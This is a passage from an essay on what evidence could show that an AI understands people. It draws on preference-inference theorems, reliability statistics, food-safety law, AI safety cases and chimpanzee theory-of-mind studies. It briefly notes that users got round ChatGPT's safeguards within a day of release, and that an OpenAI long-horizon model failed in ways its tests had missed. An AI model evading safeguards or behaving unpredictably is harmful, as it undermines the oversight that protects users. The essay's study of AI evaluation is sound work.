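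Researchers who infer motives from data rely on such assumptions too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both what language models prefer in repeated games and the flaws in how they choose. It can estimate both because it allows only one family of planners, whose members can be short-sighted, repeat themselves or have lapses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, describes a study that used where professional tennis players served to infer what they believed about their chances. The researchers assumed, among other things, that a server wants to win the game. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, but the researchers did not infer it from the serves.

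Asking Ruth about her motives does not avoid the problem either, because speech is also behaviour. A complete policy includes everything she would say in answer to any question. If she said she wished she had taken the salad, the indifferent planner would predict that remark as well as her sister would. Her words are evidence about her motives only if we assume that she is mostly sincere and knows her own mind.

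*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related point about records of a person's behaviour. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records, but the right thing to do for the person differs between them. Any procedure that uses only the records has at least a 50% chance of error in at least one of the worlds, however many records there are. The paper notes that reliable statements of preference, interventions, or good reasons for excluding one of the worlds can resolve the ambiguity. Using statements of preference still requires deciding which ones are reliable.

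Evidence of a person's internal reasoning is stronger than evidence of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he does have them. She would make the same call whether she wanted to win the hand or lose it.

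If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could reveal which motive she had. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. This evidence goes beyond behaviour, so the theorem does not cover it. But the reader must be confident that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and human brains have no such labels. The reply works by replacing an assumption about motives with one about what the inner workings represent, which is at least easier to check by experiment.

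The theorem also applies to humans judging humans, a point made in the original paper. Anyone who cites it to show that an AI cannot understand Ruth has to accept that her sister can't either. A similar argument would show that computers have no files, because the physical state of a disk does not determine what counts as a file until somebody assumes a way of reading it. Most people would conclude that the standard of proof was too high. However, Ruth's sister has a brain and an upbringing much like Ruth's, so it is unsurprising that they share assumptions, whereas an AI's assumptions come from its training and somebody has to check them.

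### What perfect prediction would leave open

The observer in the theorem can predict everything Ruth will do, so perfect prediction does not guarantee a correct explanation. The explanation matters to anyone who wants to help her. If Ruth is rational, the canteen manager should keep offering the cake, but if she is weak-willed, it would be kinder to put the salad by the till and the cake behind the counter. An AI could forecast her lunches perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between these options without assumptions like her sister's.

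Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by other researchers to put a figure on the possible damage. If a helper knows nothing about what a person wants, then whatever it does, there is some set of wants for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any helper.

High accuracy at forecasting people's choices therefore doesn't prove understanding, even in a model like Centaur, which was trained on ten million choices to make such forecasts. It can still be good evidence. The degenerate accounts match Ruth's behaviour only because the theorem takes her whole policy as given. If we have seen only what she does on Tuesdays, "she wants whatever she does" doesn't help us predict what she will do on Wednesday. That forecast needs another basis, and a model of what she wants and where she makes mistakes is a good candidate.

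Rawat and Rust give the economist's version of this point. Taking the logarithm of how often people make each choice always produces a reward function that fits the observed choices perfectly, but it is the wrong reward function, and its forecasts can fail when circumstances change. Denmark, for instance, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show how buyers would respond to a lower one. Researchers used buyers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then used those estimates to forecast what would happen at other rates. They could not have made these forecasts from purchase records without some theory of why Danes bought what they did.

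Changing the circumstances also distinguishes between the accounts that people take seriously. Suppose the canteen lets Ruth order Friday's lunch on Monday. If she is weak-willed, she will probably order salad, because the cake is out of reach. If she simply likes cake best, she will order cake. The sign-reversed account of Ruth fits either result, but an AI that explained people that way would have to say that Ruth would rather be ill, and her sister would notice the mistake.

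### What researchers have proved by assuming more

Some formal results are more encouraging, but each depends on assumptions that the theorem does not make. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) presents something like a driving test for a robot's values. The robot passes if its actions are also the best ones according to the human's own reward function. The paper assumes that the robot is rational, and that robot and human both score situations as weighted sums of the same features, though the weights may differ.

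In one example, a robot crosses an island drawn as a grid. The human gives 50 points for reaching the green goal and takes away 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue square of water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. The first is whether it would rather go to the goal than wander over more white squares, and the second is whether it prefers white squares to blue ones. Each answer rules out a range of weights the robot might give the squares. If both answers are right, every remaining set of weights leads the robot to routes the human would also consider best.

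The proof fails if the tester can only ask the robot what it would do in a given square, because the robot might do something else next time. The proof also requires a human who can write down their own reward function. When the researchers used simulated people in a driving task, their best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study using real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

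Brown and colleagues tested whether a robot shares a person's values, not whether it understands them. But one could ask the robot which route the person would prefer, and use the same mathematics to check its model of her. The assumptions would then apply to that model, and someone would still have to show that a weighted sum of features describes her well.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how much an observer who knows the planner can learn about a person's preferences. One common assumption about the planner is that people usually choose the option they prefer, but slip more often when they like the options almost equally. In the standard form of this assumption, the chance that Ruth picks cake is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is how much more she wants cake than salad. If she picks cake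 73% of the time, d is 1, and at 95%, d is about 3. An observer can therefore work out how strongly she prefers cake from how often she slips. If she never slipped, the observer could learn only that she prefers it.

With unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering every possible stretch of behaviour, an observer can recover the reward function, except for the rewards for things that cannot happen. This result depends on slips following that exact formula.

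Watching what people do reveals less than having them compare options. Suppose the canteen sells a surprise box that is equally likely to hold a brownie or a flapjack, and Ruth often buys one. Her purchases show how much she values the box on average, but not which of the two she is hoping for. This doesn't matter until the canteen starts filling nearly all the boxes with flapjacks, and then an observer can't predict whether she will keep buying them. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the environment changes, what an observer inferred from behaviour in the old one may be of almost no use in the new one. They also show that combining sources of data that are ambiguous in different ways reduces the uncertainty. Offering Ruth a brownie and a flapjack side by side would be enough to show which she prefers.

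*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) formally defines theory of mind for machines as the problem of learning a mapping from agents to models, which the system has to keep updating as it gains experience. Each model takes a description of a scene and returns "insights" about the agent in it, such as an intention, an emotion or a likely next action. For example, when children on a pavement spot an ice cream van across the road, the insight might be that they are about to cross.

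The definition specifies what a system must produce and helps in comparing designs. It includes no standard for judging whether an insight is correct, so a system that reported that everyone is indifferent to everything would still produce output of the right form. Cuzzolin doubts that developers could train a system on people's true mental states, because in realistic cases that information is unavailable and may not exist. A proof that a machine understands people would need such a standard.

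### Guarantees for AI that deals with people

Some researchers want safety guarantees for AI like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building such a guarantee from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

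Their case against relying on tests alone is strong. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

However, the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and many world models have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that could cover a million miles safely and then become less safe because human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They also acknowledge that harm, which the specification has to define, is hard to formalise.

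One way to avoid relying on psychology is to allow for a wider range of behaviour than is likely, which their definition recommends where feasible. A car that leaves enough room for a pedestrian to do anything needs no theory of why pedestrians step into the road. This approach won't work for an AI talking to a recently widowed man. If we assume he could do anything in response to any sentence, we can't prove that any reply, or even silence, is safe.

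*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn their world models from experience, in a form that people can analyse mathematically. It cites research in which the gap between a simplified model and what it describes can be measured. Such measurements would be valuable for the parts of a model that describe people, but they would require observing people.

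Skalse and Abate, two of the researchers who signed the proposal for guaranteed safety, raise the most serious doubts about modelling people formally. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they argue that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They don't think anyone will realistically build an error-free model of human behaviour. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they show that a very small error in that model can lead to a very large error about what the person wants.

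Skalse and Abate also report other researchers' experimental finding that these errors shrink as the model of behaviour improves. A better model of people is therefore useful even if it is never exact, but its developers can only find out how good it is by testing it against what people do and say.

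## The "reasonable certainty" rule in food law, and how much certainty tests can give

If testing is the only way to find out how good a model of people is, somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. Food regulators have had this problem for decades. Nobody can prove that a sweetener will never harm anyone, but manufacturers still need to know whether they may use it.

American food law states its safety standard in nearly the forum commenter's words. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Food Additives* defines a substance as safe when there is "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that its intended use does no harm. The definition adds that science cannot currently establish with complete certainty that any substance is absolutely harmless. An additive can therefore count as safe under this rule without proof that it is harmless.

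### What food law adds to the phrase

Food law makes "reasonable certainty", a phrase that is vague on its own, usable by specifying who judges it, for what use, and with what margin for error.

The rule requires reasonable certainty among competent scientists, so the manufacturer's enthusiasm and the public's alarm don't count. It is harder to say who is competent to judge an AI's grasp of human psychology. A panel would need both clinical psychologists and engineers, because a psychologist may admire an answer that the model has more or less copied from a textbook, and an engineer who would spot the copying may not notice that the answer misreads the patient.

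The certainty also applies only to a particular use. Assessors have to consider how much of the additive people will probably consume, so a dye that is safe in cake decorations may not be safe in bread. The claim that an AI understands people needs the same restriction. A model may understand office workers well enough to word a reminder about late timesheets and still be no help to two brothers who have stopped speaking over their mother's will.

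Assessors must also consider the cumulative effect of the additive and related substances in the diet. A model's small errors about people can add up too. If it slightly overestimates how much people want reassurance, it does little harm in one conversation, but a lonely man who talks to it for four hours a day will encounter the same mistake thousands of times a year.

The margin comes from another part of the Code, *Safety factors to be considered*. Unless evidence justifies a different figure, people may have at most a hundredth of the largest dose that did animals no harm. Suppose the largest dose of a sweetener that does rats no harm is 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The acceptable daily intake for people is then 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers eating that much over the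 long term consistent with "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The hundred is usually explained as a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats, multiplied by another ten in case some people are more sensitive than others.

Tests of AI have no equivalent of this factor, which works for food because harm usually rises with the dose. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that other engineers get a similar margin by building things to withstand more stress than they will meet in use. Software mostly has no measurable stress of this kind, and fails on unusual combinations of events. A model that can interpret an intricate family feud can still misread a two-line text message. Any margin has to come from other measures, such as limiting how the model is used or having a person check its output.

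Reasonable certainty in food law is open to revision. For years the FDA had told companies by letter that particular ingredients were safe. It later revoked all these opinions, because they needed to be reviewed in light of current science and the agency might no longer have copies of many of the letters. Companies that wanted a new opinion had until 23 July 1970 to send in their old letters.

The Code still doesn't say how certain the scientists must be. One toxicologist might accept 95% certainty and another might require 99.9%. Their disagreement stays hidden because both use the same hundredfold factor in the same calculation.

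### The same phrase in court

American expert witnesses often say that they hold an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". 86% of the National Commission on Forensic Science's members voted for *Use of the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"* (2016), which advised lawyers and judges to stop requiring the phrase and forensic experts to stop promoting it. The commission said that the phrase has no scientific meaning and that scientists don't routinely use it outside court.

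It traced the wording to a 1935 lawsuit over a capsized boat, in which a lawyer asked a witness whether he could determine the cause "with reasonable scientific certainty". The phrase was just the lawyer's own wording. In 1969 a federal appeals court linked it to whether judges should admit expert evidence, without analysing what it meant.

No discipline has agreed on a threshold, so witnesses and listeners each use their own. In a 2005 case about a bite mark, another appeals court took the phrase to mean "more likely than not", or anything above 50%. The commission thought jurors would more probably take it to mean 95% certainty, or proof beyond reasonable doubt. A witness who is 55% sure can therefore use the phrase truthfully and still help to convict someone.

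The commission wanted experts to describe the examination, the uncertainty in the data, the basis for their opinion and its limitations. An assessor of an AI can do the same. For example, the assessor could report that the AI correctly predicted what the caller would do next in 290 of 300 calls, which the assessor had picked at random from last year's calls to a debt helpline. That is much more useful than "We are reasonably certain that it understands people", because readers can judge whether the result applies to them. Someone who runs a service for teenagers can see that it is little evidence of how well the AI would understand their callers.

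### What a run of passes establishes

An AI that gets all n test cases right may still have a failure rate above zero. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. The assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest remaining value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

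Medical researchers call this the rule of three. They use it when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that seeing no cases does not show that a drug never causes the effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels of confidence. At 99%, for example, the limit is about 4.6/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed, with no failures, for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
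|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

An AI that failed 5% of the time would pass all 59 cases in fewer than one attempt in twenty. The 59 cases are therefore a severe test, in Mayo's sense, of the claim that the AI fails less often than that. The figures are upper limits, not best guesses. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is.

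One failure in 300 cases raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the assessor would need about 470 cases with only that one failure to get back to 1%. The 95% limit no longer holds if the assessor gives in to the temptation to discount the failed case afterwards as an unfair question.

The arithmetic also assumes that the assessor draws the cases from the situations in which people will use the AI. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody then knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. Three hundred passes on questions about American undergraduates put no limit on how often a model will misjudge market traders in Accra. Even within the sample, if only 30 of the 300 cases concern people over seventy, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is about 10%.

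AI developers have run into this problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained for long tasks. When staff began using it, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model could understand someone's first message perfectly and misunderstand her by the fortieth, so if people will use it for long conversations, each test case has to be a whole conversation.

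Test results also depend on whether the judges notice failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. That question is hard to answer in psychology, where a wrong account of a person's motives can sound sensible. If the judges miss half of the AI's mistakes, 300 apparent passes put an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, rather than 1%.

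### Why a thousand questions may be worth thirty-nine

Benchmarks often contain many versions of a few stories. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, made up of 50 versions each of 20 stories. In one story, somebody might move an object while its owner is out of the room. A model that answers one version correctly will probably answer the other 49 correctly too.

Statisticians measure this by the correlation between answers within a family, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With families of m questions and correlation r, the equivalent number of independent questions is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. For families of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5, so the 1,000 questions are worth about 39 independent ones. A perfect score then puts an upper limit of between 7% and 8% on the failure rate, compared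 with 0.3% for 1,000 independent questions. The conversion is rough because the formula strictly applies to the precision of an average, but it shows approximately how much evidence is lost.

Writing more questions of the same kind hardly helps. With 5,000 questions in each family instead of 50, the test would have 100,000 questions but still be worth slightly less than 40 independent ones. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over 100 families of ten would have made the test worth about 180. So anyone who reads that a model passed a benchmark of many thousands of items should ask how many different situations those items cover.

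Even a large and varied random sample of ordinary life contains very few unfamiliar situations. The assessor therefore also needs to test unusual cases, such as a widow who hums at her husband's funeral, and report those results separately. Combining them with the results from the random sample would make the failure rate meaningless, because nobody knows how often such cases occur.

### Failure rates that are too low to test

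Aviation has much stricter targets. The target engineers quote most often for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, there is about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Nobody can establish a rate like that by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight. Someone testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail, and someone testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. Stopping at the first failure would also be a poor test. If the testers accepted a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, they would have a better than even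 chance of approving one ten times worse. To reduce that chance to a couple of per cent, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't make the method practical, because common faults are found early and the rarer ones take longer and longer to find. For one program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated that developers would need to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Repairs can also introduce new faults. Developers who retrain a language model to stop it misreading sarcasm can't assume it still reads grief as well as before, so they have to test it again.

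According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone with no prior opinion of a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of lasting a further time t. If we count conversations instead of hours, an AI that has got through 1,000 without a serious misjudgement has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000. A developer's good record with earlier models adds only limited confidence. If its last eight models all met some standard, similar reasoning gives a 90% chance that the next one will, assuming it is the same sort of product.

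Having several systems check one another adds less certainty when they tend to fail on the same inputs. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, they would fail together only once in ten billion hours. But when the software researchers Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Language models learn from much the same text, so I expect the effect to be at least as strong among them. If three models all label the humming widow cheerful, their agreement is therefore little better evidence than one model's answer.

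Few uses of an AI that understands people require a failure rate as low as one in a billion. For ordinary uses, the obstacle is more often the time it takes to check the answers. Butler and Finelli remark that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes much longer than running the program. At a minute per answer, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need nearly 28 years to check three million answers about why people did what they did. A developer could have another language model check them, but it may make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch.

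Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the argument and found the same shift in their own field. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the testing equipment and the marking could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. When a requirement is out of reach, they would rather society openly accept a less strict one than have engineers claim more than the evidence supports.

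### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries use safety cases to set out what their evidence shows as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

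A university might want an AI to answer students' messages in the evening. The main claim might be that the AI understands worried students well enough to do this while a counsellor is on call. One supporting claim would be that it seldom misjudges how serious a message is, based on a count of its failures on a random sample of last year's messages. Another would be that it does not depend on obvious words like "hopeless", based on tests with messages in which distressed students sound cheerful. A third would be that the counsellor can step in within five minutes. A critic can then say exactly which claim is weak. The first might be, for example, if last year's students wrote differently because they knew that a human would read their messages.

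In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for what it does. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release.

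That is a real requirement, but it falls some way short of food additive regulation, which requires a company to satisfy somebody other than itself. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. It has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they get less than the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

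The assessors' first task is to examine alignment and safeguards, not whether the models understand people. The format would also suit that question, but it doesn't itself produce evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that comes from a successful process and also passes a long test. Together, these two facts are better evidence than either alone, but not dramatically better.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

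In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to judge how bad a mistake would be when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they must decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on what happens if the hypothesis is false. For example, we need much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

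Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act, which is close to what the forensic commission recommended sixty years later. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability must still decide that the evidence for it is good enough. Heather Douglas took this further in 2000, using dioxin research in which pathologists disagreed about which of the same rat liver slides showed tumours. A pathologist who is more afraid of missing a danger may count the borderline slides. People who mark an AI's answers face borderline cases too. When a student writes "lol I'm fine" and the AI moves on to her essay deadline, markers will disagree about whether the reply was tactful or a failure.

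Jeffrey's division of labour still seems mostly right to me for AI, provided the assessors publish the borderline cases. The same test results can then justify one use and rule out another.

Suppose that, compared with not using the AI, using it brings a benefit B if it understands people well enough for the job and causes a loss L if it doesn't. The AI is worth using when the probability that it understands people well enough is higher than L/(L + B), so this is the certainty required.

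An AI that drafts survey questions has to foresee that people will understate their drinking if the question sounds like their doctor's, or agree with whatever comes first. If a good draft saves the researcher twenty minutes and a bad one wastes ten, the threshold is 10/30, or 33%. She can reasonably use an AI that she thinks is probably unsuitable, because she reads every question and tries the survey on a few dozen people before it goes out.

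Suppose a man tells an AI crisis counselor that he feels calm at last and has found someone to take the dog. A trained volunteer would be alarmed and ask him directly whether he is thinking of suicide. A system that has only learned to match cheerful words with cheerful feelings would say it was glad. If missing such a message is a thousand times as bad as a helpful conversation is good, the threshold is 99.9%, and a run of 59 passes falls far short of it.

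The AI does not have to be almost perfect before anyone may use it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that human surgeons make many mistakes, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. Volunteers on crisis lines also make mistakes, and some people who call at two in the morning reach nobody. The definition of a safe food additive does not mention benefits, which is reasonable for a dye that nobody needs, but people deciding whether to use an AI on a crisis line have to consider the callers who get no help when the line is closed.

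The service could also gather evidence without relying on the AI, by having it draft replies while a volunteer reads each caller's message and decides what to send. This would test the AI on real cases from its intended use, with a competent judge for each. If the AI made no serious misjudgement in 30,000 independent conversations, its failure rate would probably be below one in 10,000. Once the volunteers stopped checking, a service that handles 100,000 conversations could still have up to ten serious misjudgements a year, and its managers would have to compare that with how many the volunteers make now.

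## Whether chimpanzees understand other minds: a precedent

Since 1978, psychologists have been testing whether chimpanzees understand other minds. The animals can't explain their answers, and nobody expects a proof. Researchers still disagree, but many have changed their views because of the evidence.

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper about Sarah, a 14-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her short films of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas, for instance ones hanging from the ceiling. The trainer paused the film, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so that he couldn't give the answer away. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on one problem, in which the man had to take cement blocks off a box before he could move it. She also did well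 on problems that didn't involve food. When the film showed a man shivering beside a heater that had gone out, she picked the photograph of a burning paper wick.

Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had worked out what the man wanted and assumed he knew how to get it. But she might have picked what she would have done in his place. To check this, they filmed the banana problems with Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", whom she didn't much like. Sarah then chose between a good outcome and a bad one, such as the man falling over the box. She gave Keith the good outcome eight times out of eight, and Bill only twice out of eight. She was evidently not just choosing what she would do herself, but it was unclear whether she was predicting what would happen or picking what she would like to see.

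### What the philosophers asked for

The man in the films had no false beliefs about his situation, so Sarah could work out the solution from the facts without considering what he believed. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested letting her see somebody turn the key or take the box away while the man wasn't looking. A prediction based on the facts would then differ from one based on the man's beliefs. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mindreading Animals*, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman also saw a problem with inferring an understanding of minds from this sort of behaviour. Their replies led to the false-belief test, which psychologists first gave to children in 1983. On this view, a test shows that someone understands beliefs only if it involves a person who is mistaken.

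Bennett also warned that an animal's actions show what it thinks only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. Armstrong and Mindermann later turned much the same difficulty into a theorem. It applies both to the researcher interpreting Sarah and to Sarah interpreting the man.

### Begging and competing for food

In the 1990s, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy asked whether chimpanzees understand that other people see, a simpler idea than belief. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, describes how seven young chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two familiar caretakers, only one of whom could see them. They immediately chose a person facing them over one with her back turned. But when one caretaker wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth, they begged from both equally often. They learned to choose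 correctly, typically within 4 to 20 trials, but how they applied this learning to new situations suggested that they were relying on faces and postures. Yet the same chimpanzees were expert at following people's gaze and took account of whether a barrier was opaque or transparent.

Other researchers suspected that chimpanzees would do better when competing for food. Hare, Call and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other. Subordinates tended to go for the piece that the dominant couldn't see. The subordinates might just have been avoiding whichever piece the dominant was walking towards, so in some trials the researchers made them choose before the dominant came in.

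This result proved hard to repeat. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (2002), ran eight experiments. Subordinates reliably ended up with more of the hidden food, but that could happen simply because dominants take what they can see. The subordinates did not show the preference for the hidden piece that Hare and colleagues had reported. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007), found the preference again, but only in some arrangements of the room. Povinelli says that Braeuer and colleagues worked hard to find out how far apart two bananas had to be. The spacing may matter for a good reason, since it affects how fierce the competition is. But if researchers try several distances, they need to report all of them, as Mayo would insist.

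### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue in *Chimpanzee minds* that better controls couldn't settle the question. They discuss an experiment in which a dominant chimpanzee, whom they call Joe, watches someone hide food. Another dominant, Mary, then takes his place, and the subordinate becomes bolder. The subordinate may have reasoned that Joe knows where the food is because he saw it, while Mary doesn't know. But it may also have used a rule about behaviour: Joe was there and facing the food, so he will probably go for it, and Mary wasn't there, so she probably won't.

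A chimpanzee cannot directly observe what another individual sees, so it can only conclude that the individual saw the food by noticing where that individual was facing. Anyone who thinks the chimpanzee drew this conclusion must also accept that it noticed the direction, and noticing the direction would be enough to produce the chimpanzee's behaviour. The philosopher Robert Lurz called this the logical problem. *Nonhuman Mindreading* quotes him as saying that every mindreading hypothesis has "a complementary behavior-reading hypothesis".

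False-belief tests have the same weakness. An ape could pass one by understanding what a person believes, or by following the rule that people look for things where they last faced them, so both hypotheses predict the same result. But an ape can only use a rule that it has learned or inherited, so a test in which no such rule is available could distinguish the two.

### Proposed ways out

Povinelli and Vonk themselves proposed one such test, adapting an idea from Heyes's *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998). A chimpanzee plays with two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one when it is over her head, but not through the red one. She then sees two people wearing the buckets, one in each. She has never seen anyone else wear them, so she can't have learned a rule about how such people behave. If she begged from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be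 "highly confident" that she thought of that person as seeing her. Researchers call this a goggles test, after versions that use goggles. A sceptic can still suggest that she learned what she herself could do under each bucket and expected the same of others, but expecting that is already quite close to understanding them.

Another reply, which Bennett made in 1978, is that one explanation in terms of mental states can replace many rules. Suppose an ape can tell in four ways that a rival doesn't know about some food, and can respond in five ways, such as stealing it or keeping quiet. Linking each sign to each response separately would take 20 rules. An ape that first concludes "he doesn't know" needs only nine links, four leading to that conclusion and five leading from it. Povinelli and Vonk accept that such savings are possible in principle, but deny that the evidence requires them. An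 ape might instead connect the signs and responses through a broad category of behaviour, such as "hasn't been near the food".

*Snipping or Editing?* discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's proposed test of this argument. In one experiment, chimpanzees stealing food preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. In another, they preferred a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. If they succeed because they understand what a rival perceives, those who do well with the tunnels should also do well with the trapdoors. If they instead follow separate rules about sight lines and noise, there is no reason to expect this. Clever or hungry animals might do well at both anyway, so the researchers would also need to measure cleverness and hunger.

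The same reasoning explains why passing different kinds of test is better evidence than passing one kind repeatedly. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ape has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests if it understands what others perceive. Without that understanding, it passes a test only if it happens to have the right rule, and the chance of that is one in three. A single pass is then 2.4 times as likely if the ape has the understanding as if it doesn't. If the four tests need unrelated rules, passing all of them is about 33 times as likely, which raises a 50% probability of understanding to 97%. If one rule is enough for all four, passing them all is only about 1.2 times as likely.

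### King Kong in the haystack

For years apes failed false-belief tests. In a competitive game used by Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), chimpanzees took account of whether a rival knew something but not of whether it was mistaken. Six-year-old children took account of both. All these tests required the animal to make a choice. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues instead tracked apes' gaze as they watched a film, a method other researchers had developed for infants.

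In the film, a man watches King Kong, an apelike character, hide in one of two haystacks. King Kong then moves to the other haystack, either while the man watches or while the man is away, and leaves before the man comes back. The man should search the second haystack if he saw the move, and the first if he didn't. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would correctly predict the man's search in only one version.

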